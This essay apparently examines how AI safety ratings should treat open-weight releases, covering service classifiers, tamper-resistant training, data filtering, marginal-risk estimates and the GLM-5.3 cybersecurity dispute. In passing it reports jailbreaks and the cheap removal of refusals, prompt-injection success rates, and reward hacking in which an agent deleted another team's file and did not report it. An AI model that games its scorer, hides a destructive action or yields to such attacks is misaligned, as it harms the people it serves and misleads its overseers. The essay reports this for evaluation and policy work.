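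Full marks for weight security would be too generous, since the company may have done nothing to earn them. Marking the item inapplicable would also be wrong in most cases. Mistral withheld Large 4's weights for about three weeks while outsiders tested it. If someone had stolen the weights during that time, Mistral could not have acted on a serious danger the testers found. Security also matters for any open-weight developer that promises to withhold models above a threshold, because the promise is worthless if the company cannot keep a withheld model secure. A rubric can fairly require such a developer to protect its weights until it decides to publish them.

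### Tests that count a service's filters

Three organisations launched public rankings or trackers of model behaviour in the first days of December 2026. They test models directly instead of grading companies on their policies, so none needs a rule about release. They still have to decide whether a closed model's service safeguards count toward its result.

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, released its Safety Index on December 1. The index combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own, which tests whether models still refuse harmful requests under common adversarial techniques. The company measures how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones of the same type, then averages the two with more weight on refusals. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would come first. The index for now covers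 only harms that almost everyone condemns, and leaves out subjects such as bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement.

In *Toward a safer future* (2026), Artificial Analysis says it tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers (separate programs that screen requests or replies). The stated aim is to simulate "how a motivated actor could engage with each model". Artificial Analysis does not deduct points for release, but under this set-up closed models get credit for their service safeguards, while open models are tested without any.

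A simple calculation gives an idea of the size of this effect. Let *m* be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses by itself, and *c* the share of the remainder that a classifier catches. The measured refusal rates are then

*r*(open) = *m*

*r*(closed) = *m* + (1 − *m*)*c*

If a model refuses 80% of harmful requests and a classifier catches three quarters of the rest, the model scores 80% as a download and 95% behind its developer's service. The classifier has a cost, because it will also block some harmless requests. Suppose it lowers the rate of harmless requests answered from 95% to 92%, and refusals count twice as much as answers. The overall score is then 85% for the open version and 94% for the closed one, though the weights are identical. (These figures are only an illustration, including the two-to-one weighting.)

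For someone worried about misuse, the difference is largely fair, because an attacker who downloads a model will not add a classifier to it. The set-up may even make open models look safer than they are, since it leaves out retraining.

The comparison is less apt for a business choosing a model. Artificial Analysis says the index is meant to help users and decision-makers pick models for their own purposes, and Mistral's point about customers' own controls applies here. The business wants to know how a model behaves after a competent company has installed it, while other readers want to know how it behaves when an attacker uses it, and one number can't serve both well.

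Artificial Analysis also separates refusals by the model from refusals by the API, which shows how much of a closed model's score depends on its service. This does not fully show how the model would behave on its own, because when a classifier blocks a request before the model receives it, nobody learns whether the model would have refused. The blocked requests are probably the more blatant ones, which the model would often have refused anyway, so a closed model's refusal rate on the remaining requests may underrate its training. Raters who want an even comparison would need developers to let them test closed models with the classifiers switched off.

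### Tests of how models behave by default

Gray Swan launched its tracker on the same day. It reports each model's result on each benchmark but gives developers no overall score, so any effect of release appears only in the individual results. Zico Kolter, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, supports testing open models as they come because an organisation may download one, host it and give it to its employees. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him: "You want to know there is reasonable alignment in there by default." Kolter is concerned about a customer who adds nothing to the model, while Artificial Analysis is concerned about an attacker, but both reasons justify testing an open model without a developer's filters.

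How badly open models do depends on the benchmark. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies its scorer without properly doing the job, or reaches its goal by doing something it shouldn't. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was still using and did not report it. Faisal reports that the four open-weight models cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs. The seven best models were all from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the best of them cheated in 0.8%. But the two worst models, xAI's Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%), were also closed. Google's newer Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, which includes the best open model's rate.

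The gap was much wider on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had a 94.3% chance of falling to at least one of 15 attacks, and the open Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had a 64.7% chance. Two Gemini 4 models did best, at 2.3% and 2.5%. Better training could explain the whole gap, but protections on the closed services could also explain part of it, since outsiders can reach those models only through a service. A rater would have to rule out the effect of those protections before treating the benchmark as a measure of training.

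Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it says it pays for its public evaluations itself and keeps control of the results. It is also working with Nvidia on twelve more benchmarks, partly to improve the testing of open-weight models. Nothing in the results so far suggests that Gray Swan favored Nvidia. Nvidia's Nemotron finished last on prompt injection, and it was the easiest of 24 models to break in Gray Swan's November contest.

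The third ranking covers only open models. Arena, a company which ranks models by users' blind votes, published it on December 3. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026) that Arena took 735 dangerous requests, involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy, from 180,000 real conversations between users and AI. It gave each request five times to each of 15 open-weight models, which ran as agents in a sandbox without internet access, and used other models to judge whether they had helped. On average, the tested models complied in about 15% of runs, and they complied with 28.8% of requests at least once in five tries.

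That average doesn't show whether open models are less safe than closed ones, because Arena tested no closed models. Arena presents the ranking as a preview and a comparison among open models. The spread among those models is more useful for designing a rubric. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, complied in 3.6% of runs, and M3.1 Flash, from China's MiniMax, complied in 44.2%, about twelve times as often. All 15 models have public weights, so release cannot explain the difference. A flat penalty would take the same number of points from both developers, so other indicators would have to measure the difference between them.

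Arena also found that looking only at a model's final reply can miss harm. 凤凰网 reports that in 29.5% of cases, a model took some action before refusing. This matters for any comparison with hosted models, whose developers could in principle monitor an agent's actions and stop it partway.

Arena plans to test closed models next by the same method. It will then have to decide, as Artificial Analysis already has, whether a request blocked by a developer's service counts as the model's refusal.

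## What a developer gives up by publishing weights

Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 shows how a developer gives up its service safeguards by publishing weights. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks, while selected security partners used the model in controlled environments. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai had also trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Once the weights were out, anyone could run the model without the screening or monitoring.

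### Safeguards before and after release

| Safeguard | On a hosted service | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Users can try to get past them with clever prompts | Come with the weights, but holders can remove them |
| Filters | The developer screens every request and reply | The developer can publish a filter too, but users choose whether to run it |
| Monitoring | The developer can spot misuse and investigate | The developer sees nothing that happens on private copies |
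| Identity checks | The developer decides who gets access | The developer can check who downloads from it, but not who gets a copy later |
| Account bans | The developer cuts the user off | There is no account to close |
| Patches | Every user gets the fix | The developer can publish a fixed version, but old copies still work |
| Withdrawal | Access ends for everyone | Official downloads end, but copies remain |

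Refusals are the only safeguard in the table that always comes with the weights, and people can remove them cheaply. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost for GLM-5.3 at about $1,200. Most people who want a model without refusals don't have to pay that, because others share theirs. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored", which mean that someone has removed the safeguards. The platform took down one offered for cyberattacks, but many others remained.

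GLM-5.3's refusals were weak even before anyone altered the model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The team works for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, so a rater would want someone else to repeat the comparison.

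Filters keep some value after release. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that users can trivially disable a filter that comes with a model, but that it still helps against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and gives other developers something to build into their products. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have all published such filter models. This partly supports Mistral's argument about its customers, because a bank that wants controls can add them, and a developer can make that easier.

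Identity checks and bans don't carry over to published weights in the same way. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. Z.ai's restrictions, by contrast, were temporary.

A developer that publishes a model's weights also gives up the ability to undo the release if something goes wrong. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. The UK AI Security Institute says that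 developers of open models can still slow a model's spread by stopping downloads, and that a safer replacement can make the old version obsolete sooner.

CFG notes that people can jailbreak even heavily protected closed models. A developer that publishes weights therefore gives up imperfect protections and the chance to improve them after they fail.

### How well safeguards resist retraining

A developer could make up for part of this loss with safeguards that survive retraining, but few have done so. Researchers often measure tamper resistance in steps, where each step is one small update to the weights. Casper and colleagues found that the best result to hold up under outside testing was only several hundred steps, although designers of defences often report higher figures. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, including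 five with special defences. Every model's safeguards failed against at least one kind of tampering, while the model kept most of its general ability.

The most promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, a project by the UK AI Security Institute, the nonprofit research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model learned from the full data, and others from data without text on dual-use biology, meaning knowledge useful for both medicine and weapons.

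The team's filter first searched each document for terms from a blocklist. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of the terms and went straight into the training data. A small classifier then checked whether the rest dealt with the unwanted topics. The whole process used less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the blocklist caught, about 8% of the main training set.

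The team tested the models with public multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A model can get 46% of these right by always picking the longest answer, so the team left out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. The filtered models knew much less about the unwanted topics than the unfiltered model, and did no better than chance when judging each answer without seeing the alternatives. They did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

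The team then tried to put the knowledge back by retraining the models on the kind of text that the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted this for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with the best protections added after training. They also kept their safeguards when the team retrained them on ordinary encyclopedia text, whereas the protections added after training quickly stopped working. A Mistral customer, such as a bank, could therefore remove some kinds of safeguard without meaning to when it fine-tunes a model on its own documents.

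O'Brien and colleagues are cautious about how much this achieves. Ten thousand steps took about 17 hours on two chips, and someone who can run that many can run more at little extra cost. They think good training data may be harder to get than computing power, since the harmless datasets and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make. But nobody has established how much effort a dangerous dataset would take.

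Filtering also has clear gaps:

- **Supplied text.** The filtered models could answer questions about the missing topics when the team gave them a passage containing the answer. A protection added after training helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood retraining and supplied text together. (Someone who already has the text can often use it without a model, so the extra help may be small.)
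- **Behaviour.** Filtering doesn't reliably stop a model from producing abuse or agreeing to harmful requests, probably because neither requires precise knowledge.
- **Access to the missing data.** *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) covers models that learn from protein sequences. After the researchers retrained a filtered model on the withheld data and fine-tuned it, they could measure no gap between it and an unfiltered model.

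Cybersecurity may be the largest gap. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can remove a model's skill at attacking computers without also removing its skill at defending them. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, so it did not want to remove either skill. The best evidence for tamper resistance therefore concerns biology, while the open models that caused the most alarm in 2026 did so because of their hacking ability.

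Later work makes filtering harder to undo, but the amount of retraining required is still small. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested removing individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. In the largest models, restoring the missing knowledge took 13 times as much text after token filtering as after unlearning, a method that tries to make a finished model forget. After document filtering, it took only 1.5 times as much text as after unlearning. Larger models also needed less retraining relative to the computing power used to train them.

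In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further by pushing the model away from unwanted knowledge throughout its original training. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. At about a billion parameters, their model needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage grew with size, from 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's original training text.

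The figures from the two projects are hard to compare because the models, subjects and tests differed. Filtering alone withstood 300 million tokens in one project and 0.1 million in the other. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when a model could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one, which is probably easier than answering hard questions about it. A rater should not compare one developer's "20 times harder" with another's "10,000 steps" unless both come from the same test.

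### Open problems, and what developers report

Casper and colleagues, who include Dan Hendrycks and Zico Kolter, list 16 unsolved technical problems in five areas:

- **Training data.** Researchers don't know which kinds of harm filtering can prevent, how well it works across languages and in larger models, or when dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless text.
- **Training methods.** They lack unlearning methods that last, reliable ways to give a model false beliefs about dangerous procedures, and models that resist using harmful information from a search.
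- **Tampering tests.** They have no settled benchmark and no agreement on which alterations represent the worst case. They also need ways to find the attacks and defences that matter without trying them all, and to test thousands of models.
- **Staged release.** A developer could keep part of a model on its own servers, but attackers might reconstruct that part, and the arrangement slows the model down. Tying a model to particular hardware or encrypting it may not be practical.
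- **Tracing.** Marks hidden in a model often disappear when someone alters it. Working out which models descend from which is hard on a large platform, and proving how a developer trained a model takes too much computing power.

The researchers also checked what developers had reported about ten widely downloaded model families from 2025. For six of the families, developers mentioned choosing training data for safety. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what the model could do after hostile retraining. No developer mentioned tamper-resistant training or staged release. The researchers caution that developers may have done things they did not report.

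According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI retrained gpt-oss for harmful purposes and reported that the altered versions did not reach its thresholds for high capability. This is evidence about what the model can do after tampering, rather than about whether its safeguards resist tampering. If that result is right, removing the safeguards matters less because the model has less dangerous capability for them to block. The same report identifies an evidence gap on how well safeguards for open models work in practice.

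The Future of Life Institute's fine-tuning indicator does not penalize an open-weight developer whose safeguards resist tampering. On present evidence, hardly any developer of a strong general-purpose model could meet that condition, so for now the indicator is almost a deduction for releasing a flagship model's weights. A designer who wants open-weight developers to be able to earn the points could also accept a test showing that a fully altered model is still not dangerous.

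### Dangers discovered after release

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the power to act on anything people discover about the model later, even if it tested the model thoroughly, including altered versions, and found nothing alarming. Such discoveries are likely enough to matter because people find new ways to get more out of existing models. Casper and colleagues note that a little fine-tuning, or letting a model reason in repeated rounds, can raise its abilities well above the advertised level.

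A simple example shows how much this could be worth. Open release yields 10 units of benefit in each of two periods, and a hosted service yields 6, because fewer people can use and adapt the model. With probability *p*, someone discovers a danger after the first period. If the weights are out, the danger costs 200 units in the second period. If the developer hosts the model, it withdraws it and loses only that period's benefit. The expected values are

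Release = 10 + 10 − 200*p* = 20 − 200*p*

Hosting = 6 + 6(1 − *p*) = 12 − 6*p*

Release and hosting are equal when 8 = 194*p*, so the break-even probability is about 4%. Release is better below that, despite being irreversible, and hosting is better above it, even if the developer will probably never need to withdraw the model.

The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how much harm the danger would cause. If that harm is *D*, the break-even probability is 8/(*D* − 6).

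| Cost of the danger (*D*) | Release is better if the chance of danger is below |
|---|---|
| 14 or less | 100% |
| 20 | 57% |
| 50 | 18% |
| 200 | 4.1% |
| 2,000 | 0.4% |

Irreversibility is no reason to lower the score for releasing a small translation model, because the worst harm discovered later might be smaller than the benefits of openness. If a model might turn out to help with attacks on hospitals or power grids, even a small chance of discovering this after release could outweigh the benefits. The argument therefore supports a penalty that rises with capability rather than a flat one. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel reach a similar position in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, which calls for stricter conditions on the release of more advanced models.

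This reasoning assumes that, as models become more capable, harm becomes more likely or its severity grows faster than the benefits of openness. Otherwise the penalty should not rise, because more capable models also bring greater benefits, and if every quantity in the example doubled, the break-even probability would stay the same. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about the danger. It compared models with and without their safeguards in two families, from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, and found that removing the safeguards added more dangerous capability in larger models. It did not measure whether the benefits of openness grew as quickly.

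The example also leaves out the option of hosting the model first and publishing the weights later, as Mistral and Z.ai both did. If the developer hosts for one period and releases only if no danger has appeared, the expected value is 6 + 10(1 − *p*), or 16 − 10*p*. That beats permanent hosting at any probability below 100%, and beats immediate release once *p* exceeds about 2%. But it works only if the hosted period is long enough to reveal the danger. Z.ai waited two weeks and Mistral about three. Ordinary use of a hosted model also can't reveal what people will do by retraining it.

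### If the capability will spread anyway

Developers can also lose control of closed models. Thieves can steal the weights, a rival may publish an equally capable model, and competitors can distil a model by training their own on its answers. The White House said in an April 2026 memorandum that distilled models do not match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity abilities of Z.ai's GLM 5.1.

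All three possibilities affect the example in the same way. Let *q* be the probability that an equally dangerous model reaches the public even if the developer keeps its own closed. Hosting is then worth 12 − 6*p* − 200*pq*, and the break-even probability becomes 8/(194 − 200*q*). If *q* is 50%, the break-even probability rises from about 4% to 8.5%. If *q* is 90%, it rises to 57%, and the case for hosting mostly disappears. A developer who cites theft, distillation or competition therefore has to argue that the capability will almost certainly spread soon.

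Theft is unlikely to raise *q* that far by itself. A thief may keep the model private, so the harm could be much smaller than after a public release. Distillation takes time and many requests, and a developer that hosts its model may notice some of them. People also misuse closed models without stealing or copying them, as the espionage campaign on Anthropic's service showed. The example ignores this harm from hosting, although Anthropic could end that campaign's access.

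Competition is the more serious objection. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government testing centre CAISI, found that this open model, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as a closed model from December 2025, and about as capable in cybersecurity as one from February. Closed models therefore led by four to six months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, using data from 2025, put the general lag at about a year. The next version, GLM-5.3, came close to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to trusted partners earlier in the year. Vonk reports that on a test of building complete exploits for a known browser flaw, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56.

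A delay of a few months can still be valuable if defenders use it. According to Fasano and colleagues, partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software during Mythos Preview's restricted release. Z.ai would answer that restriction leaves out many people who need such tools, including the open-source developers and small security teams it argued should have them. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders. The harm they feared was also not visible by early October. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that more than a month after the model's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. A month is a short time, though, and attacks that use a downloaded model are hard to trace.

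The appeal to competition is weakest for whichever developer is ahead. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out, so Z.ai could point to equally capable closed models but not to an open one. If every developer assumes another would have published within months, each can call its own release harmless while together they make the capability public much sooner. A rater can avoid this problem by counting only models that are already available when estimating the risk a release adds, and by giving little weight to forecasts about competitors.

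### Releases that nobody can undo

Irreversibility also creates a problem for later editions of a rating. Copies of a dangerous model still exist even if the company that published it three years ago has behaved well since. Stable Diffusion 1.x, an image generator released in 2022, is still used for deepfakes. Casper and colleagues include it among the models that researchers named in 2025 as common tools for making them, although many better image generators had appeared by then. A rule that halved the deduction every year would have cut it to an eighth after three years, while the model was still causing harm.

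A permanent deduction may discourage a company from releasing weights if it knows the deduction will last, but after a release it gives the company no reason to improve, because nothing the company does can remove it. It would also penalize developers with a long history of openness the most, even if their recent decisions were careful.

How long a release should affect the score depends on what the score measures. If it measures how careful the developer is, the decision to release should count only in the edition that covers it. Later editions should count only how the developer deals with the consequences. It can still stop official downloads, publish a safer replacement and warn users about a newly discovered danger. If the score measures risk, it should keep counting the old model for as long as the model gives people a dangerous ability they could not easily get elsewhere.

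The Future of Life Institute's index does neither consistently. Its fine-tuning indicator depends on a company's current flagship, so Meta's Llama models stopped counting as frontier releases when Meta introduced Muse Spark, although every existing copy still worked. The new closed model did not change how dangerous those copies were, so the index should have kept penalizing Meta for them, or never have done so if they were too weak to matter.

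## Estimating the added risk of a release

An old Llama model that anyone could swap for a better one adds little danger, however many copies exist. How much any release adds depends on what people could do without it, and marginal risk expresses this as a subtraction:

*M* = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

The second term covers everything else attackers could use, including search engines, ordinary hacking tools, closed models and the open models people already have. People who agree about what a new model can do can still disagree about *M* because they make different assumptions about the world without that model.

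Suppose one kind of attack would cause 100 units of harm a year if attackers had only ordinary tools. Closed AI models raise that to 130, existing open models raise it to 135, and a new open model would raise it to 138. The new model's marginal risk is 3 units, and its developer will quote that figure. A critic of open weights could reply that open models together add 8 units, and a critic of AI could reply that AI adds 38. All three figures are correct, but only 3 units of harm depend on the decision to release this model.

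### Six steps for each threat

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes six steps for estimating marginal risk, based on methods from computer security. Most of its 25 authors worked at universities or nonprofits, but a few worked at companies with an interest in openness, such as Meta and Hugging Face. An analyst applies the steps to each threat separately, and the paper does this for two threats as things stood in early 2024.

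| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals or online groups alter pictures of acquaintances and public figures |
| Existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools and need only one flaw | People already use Photoshop and face-swapping; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
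| Existing defences | Defenders layer their protections, run the same tools and pay people who report flaws | Platforms can take images down, but the software runs on ordinary devices |
| Evidence of marginal risk | No known case of attackers succeeding at this with open models | Users fine-tune open models to depict particular people, and victims have come forward |
| Ease of defending against the new risk | Defenders can use AI too, and know their own systems better | Nobody can recall the base models, but authorities can act against specialised versions |
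| Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders keep better access to tools, and AI does not dramatically shift the balance | Released models stay in use even if later ones have strong safeguards |
| Result | Low | Considerable |

Open image models gave people without technical skill an ability they had lacked, whereas attackers looking for software flaws already had good tools. Irreversibility does not explain the different results, because nobody can recall the weights in either case.

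The analyst can also compare open release with release through an API. Kapoor and colleagues wanted that comparison to include the failures of closed safeguards. They doubted, for example, that a closed developer could reliably spot people with bad intentions who are looking for flaws, because defenders make the same requests.

The authors then checked seven earlier studies, each on a different threat, against the six steps. Six of the studies were incomplete. The authors stressed that an incomplete study may still be correct, but can't show by itself that open models increase the risk. It can't show that the risk is low either, so a developer would also be wrong to cite the lack of good studies as reassurance. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), published in November, notes that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with what is already available.

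Kapoor and colleagues also listed limits of their method. It does not weigh risks against benefits or count what the public loses when a developer withholds a model, and it can't cover threats that nobody has thought of. Another weakness, visible in the table, is that the low result for software flaws rested on the assumption that AI would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders, which was in dispute by 2026.

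### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, pointed out that a determined attacker would not use the released version. So before OpenAI published gpt-oss, they built the version such an attacker might make and compared it with models that people could already use.

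OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker who had expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They first retrained gpt-oss to comply with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none of them, without damaging its general abilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, giving it a web browser, and in cybersecurity, giving it hacking-contest problems to practice on.

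The team compared the retrained gpt-oss with a version of OpenAI's closed o3 model that did not refuse requests, and with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. On four biology tests, gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. It matched or slightly beat the best open rival on three of the tests and clearly beat it on the fourth, which covered troubleshooting laboratory work. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran further tests, on which gpt-oss averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points more than DeepSeek's model. Gpt-oss also did worse than o3 in cybersecurity. OpenAI had placed o3 below its high-risk threshold in both biology and cybersecurity. It concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little biological capability, and this conclusion contributed to its decision to publish the model.

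The comparison with open models probably overstates the risk that gpt-oss adds. Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss but not its rivals, and they acknowledge that this understates what an attacker could do with the rivals. Suppose retraining raises gpt-oss from 50 to 58 on some test, and a rival scores 54 without retraining. Gpt-oss appears to add 4 points, but if the same retraining would raise the rival to 62, gpt-oss adds nothing.

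The comparison with o3 is biased in the other direction, toward understating the added risk. A version of o3 without refusals shows what attackers could get if every safeguard on the closed model failed. Wallace and colleagues treat this as an upper bound. Real attackers would get less from o3, so gpt-oss could add to what they have even though it is the weaker model. The study is therefore better evidence that gpt-oss added little to what attackers could get from open models than to what they could get from closed ones. OpenAI had a commercial interest in the answer, which makes SecureBio's tests more valuable, but those tests covered only biology.

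### The dispute over GLM-5.3

A year later, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came much closer to the best closed models. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic concluded in September 2026 that GLM-5.3's lax safeguards "significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors". They found that the model, like Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview, could build a complete exploit without human help. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had based its own release policy on the danger of such models, so it had an interest in reaching this conclusion.

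A rater can check Anthropic's account of the model's ability against other sources. Fasano and colleagues cite the US government's CAISI, which called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. According to Axios, Z.ai itself reported that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of developing exploits, only those two scored higher than GLM-5.3 among the models Z.ai tested. Some scores may overstate the model's ability. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular found GLM-5.3 could carry out attacks with several stages, but also that it violated instructions.

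Fasano and colleagues easily got past GLM-5.3's safeguards, but an attacker could have cheaply removed even strong refusals. Their result is therefore better evidence about how much care Z.ai took than about how much risk the release added.

The size of the added risk depends on what attackers could have used instead of GLM-5.3. They had three kinds of alternative.

Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers can already find many of the flaws that Mythos finds, without using such models. This is a good argument that a release adds little risk if the attackers are already skilled. But it is weaker if the model would let unskilled people find flaws, or let skilled attackers find far more of them.

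**Earlier open models.** Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In principle, someone else could have made a similar model from GLM-5.2, so part of the risk may have come from the earlier release. But few criminal groups have Z.ai's staff and computers, so GLM-5.3 probably gave most attackers capabilities they would not otherwise have had.

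People already misuse closed models. In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. But using a closed model carries a risk for attackers that no capability test measures. The security researcher Joshua Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that attackers who used closed models risked exposing their methods, goals and targets to defenders. He thinks this limited their use of AI agents until GLM-5.2 removed the risk.

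Saxe's argument can make a large difference to the estimate. Imagine 100 attackers who each cause one unit of harm if they get AI help and none if they don't. An open model and a closed one are equally capable, and 80 of the attackers have the skill and hardware to run the open one. If a share *s* of the 100 could already use the closed model without anyone stopping them, and all of those are among the 80, the release adds

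*M* = 80 − 100*s*

The release adds 5 units if closed safeguards are poor and *s* is 75%, but 70 units if they are good and *s* is 10%. Comparing capability alone would give zero in both cases. Anthropic's threat report shows that *s* is above zero, but not how far above, because the company can count only the misuse it detects.

The calculation should also subtract the harm that defenders prevent with GLM-5.3, and if they prevent enough, *M* would be negative. But attackers can use a model on the day it is released, while a hospital that learns of a flaw may need weeks to install the fix.

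### Lambert's reassessment

In early October, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models in the newsletter *Interconnects*, concluded from GLM-5.3's quiet first month that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos itself had leaked in April. He expected more incidents, but as a faster growth of existing trouble rather than a sudden jump.

A wave of disclosures of critical software flaws followed, which people began to call Black October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on October 30, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his earlier view but admitted he was nervous about it and said he was not a cybersecurity expert. He now doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how companies handle software, and he gave more credit to people who had warned of a period of instability. He also treated the strain on the specialists who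 respond to attacks as a sign that the system was working.

Black October is weaker evidence against open models than it seems. A disclosure means someone reported a flaw, often so that others could fix it, and defenders using closed models were also finding thousands of flaws. Both Black October and the quiet month before it are evidence about total harm, but the added risk depends on what would have happened without GLM-5.3, which nobody can observe.

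Lambert's best example shows the gap between building an exploit and harming someone with it. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. An attacker would still have to put the site online, attract victims and profit from their files. A model's score for building exploits can therefore overstate the harm it adds, or understate it if the model also helps with those other stages. Anthropic's threat report describes the danger across all stages of an attack as more pronounced than the danger from exploits alone.

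We also need to quantify what Lambert calls "acceleration" before we can find it reassuring. If Mythos had leaked in April, attackers would have had its abilities about five months before GLM-5.3 supplied similar ones. At 10 units of extra harm a month, the leak would have caused 50 units of extra harm, and defenders would also have lost their head start.

### Mistral Large 4

Mistral released Large 4 on October 29, after GLM-5.3 was already out, so its marginal risk should be smaller unless it can do something dangerous that earlier open models could not. Mistral's announcement reports that Large 4 scored 51% on the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, which measures how well a model finds, confirms and repairs flaws in code. Two of the six other models in Mistral's chart scored higher, at 56% and 57%. If both were available for download by October 29, Large 4 did not raise the best open score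 on that index. However, the index includes repair work, so a model with an average score could still be unusually good at attacks.

Mistral also reports that Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious cybersecurity requests, the highest rate it measured among open models. These refusals should reduce casual misuse, but the rate is of little help in estimating what people could do after retraining the model. A rater would need a test like OpenAI's for that.

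The October preview is less reassuring than it first seemed, because Mistral trained the model for another three weeks before publishing the weights. Mistral reports large gains in coding and defensive cybersecurity from that period. The model's score on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, rose from 28% to 41%. Anyone who tested only the preview tested a weaker model than the one people downloaded. Mistral kept working with security companies during those weeks, so some of them may have tried later versions. A rater should ask which version each tester had, and whether anyone repeated the tests for dangerous abilities on the final weights.

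### How far open models lag behind

If open models are far behind closed ones, a new open release may seem to add little risk. Several organisations measured the lag in 2026 and got similar results.

Hugging Face published its autumn survey, Reynolds (2026), *State of Open Source on Hugging Face*, on November 30. According to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), the survey found that leading open models reach scores similar to those of closed models two to five months later. Epoch AI uses its own index of overall capability, while Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the length of tasks that models can complete. The UK AI Security Institute looked only at cybersecurity.

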